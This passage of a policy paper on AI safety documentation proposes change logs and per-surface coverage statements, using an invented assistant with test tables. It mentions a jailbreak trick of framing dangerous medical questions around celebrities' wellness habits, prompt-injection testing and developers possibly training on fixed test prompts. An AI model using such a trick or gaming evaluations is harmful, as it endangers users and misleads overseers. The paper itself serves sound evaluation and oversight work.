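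The triggers are meant to replace phrases such as "material change", which existing rules rarely tie to a measurable change in behaviour. Abraham and Bucknall treat any numerical thresholds as illustrative and do not say who should set them. Their proposal applies mainly to hosted models, whose developers control each change.

The component trigger is the most useful one for surfaces because it needs no measurement. If a developer loosens a browser agent's filter, it has to log the change even if no test score changes. The other two triggers depend on where the developer runs its fixed prompts. If it runs them only through the API, it won't notice a change to the filter in its chat app, so it would have to run them on every surface. The list also leaves out the opening of a new surface, so a company could put an existing model behind a new voice mode and argue that it had changed none of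 the listed components.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues illustrate a log entry with an invented health chatbot. Users find they can get dangerous medical advice by framing their questions around celebrities' wellness habits. The developer gives the problem a hazard number, makes a filter more sensitive to such questions and adds a line to the system prompt. It then publishes version 1.3 of the card with the date, the hazard number and the parts it changed.

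Such an entry would meet the component duty. Readers learn from it that the developer changed the filter, but it includes no test result showing how often the trick still works. If the chatbot also had a voice mode, readers would need to know whether the new filter covered it.

### A coverage statement for an invented assistant

None of these formats alone gives the configuration, dates, inherited results and gaps for every surface, but a short statement can. The example below is for Larch, an invented assistant. Its text chat, voice mode and browser agent launched on 2 March and run the snapshot Larch-0210. Its fine-tuning API launched on 4 May and lets customers train copies of that snapshot.

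| Surface | Configuration |
|---|---|
| Text chat | App prompt 3, web search, input and output filters on |
| Voice | Same prompt and filters, no web search; a separate program converts speech to text and replies to speech |
| Browser agent | Agent prompt 5, scaffold 1.4; reads pages, clicks and types; asks before payments; injection monitor on |
| Fine-tuning API | Customer's own prompt; screening of uploaded data and output filter on |

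In the results, days count from the opening of each surface, so day −20 is 20 days before customers had access.

| Surface | Harmful requests fulfilled | Successful prompt injections | Hacking exercises solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text chat | Day −20: 12 of 600 (2%) | Day −12: 4 of 400 (1%) | Inherited |
| Voice | Inherited; day 15: 9 of 300 (3%) | Not applicable (no outside content) | Inherited |
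| Browser agent | Day −9: 20 of 250 (8%) | Day −5: 10 of 500 (2%) | Inherited |
| Fine-tuning API | Day 40: 7% on average | Not tested | Not tested |

The developer adds four notes:

- *Harmful requests in voice.* This result comes from text chat. The model receives only a transcript, with the same prompt and filters. The test on day 15 used recordings of 60 adults. No test covers children's voices.
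- *Hacking.* The result comes from an internal version of the same snapshot, which solved 11 of 40 exercises on day −30. That version had no refusals or filters, and it had a terminal as well as all the tools on the three surfaces.
- *Fine-tuning.* The developer trained five copies on 1,000 ordinary examples each and repeated the 600 requests from text chat. The copies fulfilled 4% to 10% of them.
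- *Changes.* Since day 33, the browser agent no longer asks before payments under $10. The developer has not repeated the injection test.

Even this short statement lets readers question the developer's reasoning. The transcript argument is plausible for the words of a request, but it doesn't cover risks that lie in the speaker's voice, a limit stated in the note. The 300 recordings also don't settle whether voice is worse than text for adults. With nine failures, the true failure rate in voice could be anywhere from about 1.4% to 5.6%, so voice might be no worse than text or more than twice as bad.

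The reason for applying the hacking result to the three surfaces is stronger, because the model has fewer tools there than the internal version had. That reason doesn't extend to the fine-tuning API, where a customer could train a copy on hacking exercises, so the developer is right to mark that cell "Not tested".

The fine-tuned copies received the same 600 requests as text chat, so readers can compare the two rates. The rise from 2% to 7% again gives a number needed to harm of 20, this time counted in harmful requests. The browser agent's 8% isn't comparable with the 2% in text because the agent was given tasks to carry out on websites, not questions.

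The dates matter as well, because customers used the fine-tuning API for 40 days before anyone could read a safety result for it, and the injection result for the browser agent is out of date for small payments. Evaluation reports often omit dates. Gringras cites an audit of 4,766 academic papers on language model evaluations, which found that only 18.4% stated when the evaluation took place.

### Objections

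**Length.** Chae and colleagues take seriously the evidence that compulsory disclosures such as privacy notices often fail to inform people, cost money and crowd out more useful information. They reply that model cards are for technically skilled readers and that a template should be selective. Their template has nine sections. Their argument holds for a company building on an API, but less well for someone choosing a voice assistant at home.

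The length of a coverage statement depends on the number of surfaces and tests, not on every possible combination of tools and settings. Larch's results table has 12 cells, and 20 tests on six surfaces would need 120, which still fits on a few pages. To reduce the work, Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose that the software that builds a product also write its card. The same software could block a release if, for example, a known hazard had no fix on record. A developer could add a rule that blocks the launch of a surface with an empty cell. Software can copy version numbers reliably, but a person still has to decide whether an inherited result is justified.

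An attacker might use a cell marked "Not tested" to decide where to start. Sidhpurwala and colleagues compare this worry with early criticism of open-source software, where publishing the code led outsiders to find more flaws and developers to fix them sooner. They recommend publishing the design, test methods and general hazards, but sharing attack prompts, filter thresholds and ways around the filters only with trusted parties.

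The comparison with software security is only partly reassuring. A programmer can usually fix a hole in code permanently, whereas OpenAI expects prompt injection to remain a threat. Still, attackers can easily test a public surface, while most customers can't practically find out what the developer tested. Secrecy is easier to justify when a developer knows of a specific flaw and hasn't yet fixed it. The developer can then describe the flaw after fixing it, as OpenAI did with the vulnerabilities that CAISI found in ChatGPT agent. For biological and hacking risks, a developer could report the test date, the configuration and whether the result crossed its threshold, but withhold the exercises.

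Companies may not want rivals to see how their products work. Sidhpurwala and colleagues argue that the basic design of AI models is no longer the source of their value, and that companies classify far more data as secret than necessary. They would also let a company keep a full card for its own staff and publish a shorter one. A coverage statement reveals less than their template, since customers can already see which surfaces exist and a label such as "prompt 3" identifies a system prompt without printing it. Companies may have better grounds for secrecy about a voice product's background model or the order in which a router tries several models. A label would work there too, if it changed whenever the component did.

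Abraham and Bucknall also expect companies to resist their proposed triggers because logging raises costs, exposes companies to audits and limits their freedom to change products quietly. They point out that makers of aircraft, medicines and medical devices already follow rules on reporting changes. Some companies may also fear that a court would read a list of known risks as an admission of negligence. That fear is reasonable, but it applies to any honest safety report.

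The hardest objection to answer is that developers fill in their own forms, so they can tick boxes without real testing. Chae and colleagues hope that selective disclosure will be harder if a developer's card, usage policy and licence have to agree. But a company can write three consistent documents about tests it barely ran. Their other suggestion, checks by outside auditors and by the platforms that host models, is more promising.

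The form can help a little by requiring entries such as "Day −9: 20 of 250", which, unlike a ticked box, commit the developer to a number that an outsider could challenge. A developer could still choose 250 easy tasks, or train its model on the fixed prompts that set off a trigger. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or giving trusted outsiders a secret set, but accept that neither would fully solve the problem.

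Outsiders also need permission to run their own tests. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test a service in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, notify the company and have no commercial aim. With such protection, a researcher could repeat Larch's 600 text requests and publish the result without fear of losing their account.

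### What developers have adopted

Developers have widely adopted only the older and looser formats. Chae and colleagues found that 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 had a model card. Hugging Face built the format into its site after some of the people behind the 2018 proposal had moved there. Only 376 of the models had safety-specific information, and that number may be too high if it comes from the study's keywords, which include general words such as "capabilities" and "availability". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each design their own cards.

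The newer formats have seen little use. Ghosh and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most reporting formats remained proposals on paper, without the software needed for wide use. Software fills in their own Evaluation Cards from results that others have published, so the cards show what researchers can collect rather than what developers have agreed to do. The formats from Gringras and from Sidhpurwala and colleagues have published code, which makes them easier to try. The change log on OpenAI's Astra card is close to the version history that *Blueprints of Trust* recommends, though OpenAI may have arrived at it independently.

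User demand doesn't seem to push developers to report more fully. In the study of 500 models, download counts explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety and governance terms a model card contained. Counting terms is a crude measure of a card's quality, but the result fits the history of model cards on Hugging Face, where the platform supplied the form and nearly everyone then used it. Companies that host other developers' models could do the same for deployment surfaces, for instance by adding fields for tools, modalities and test dates to each model's page.
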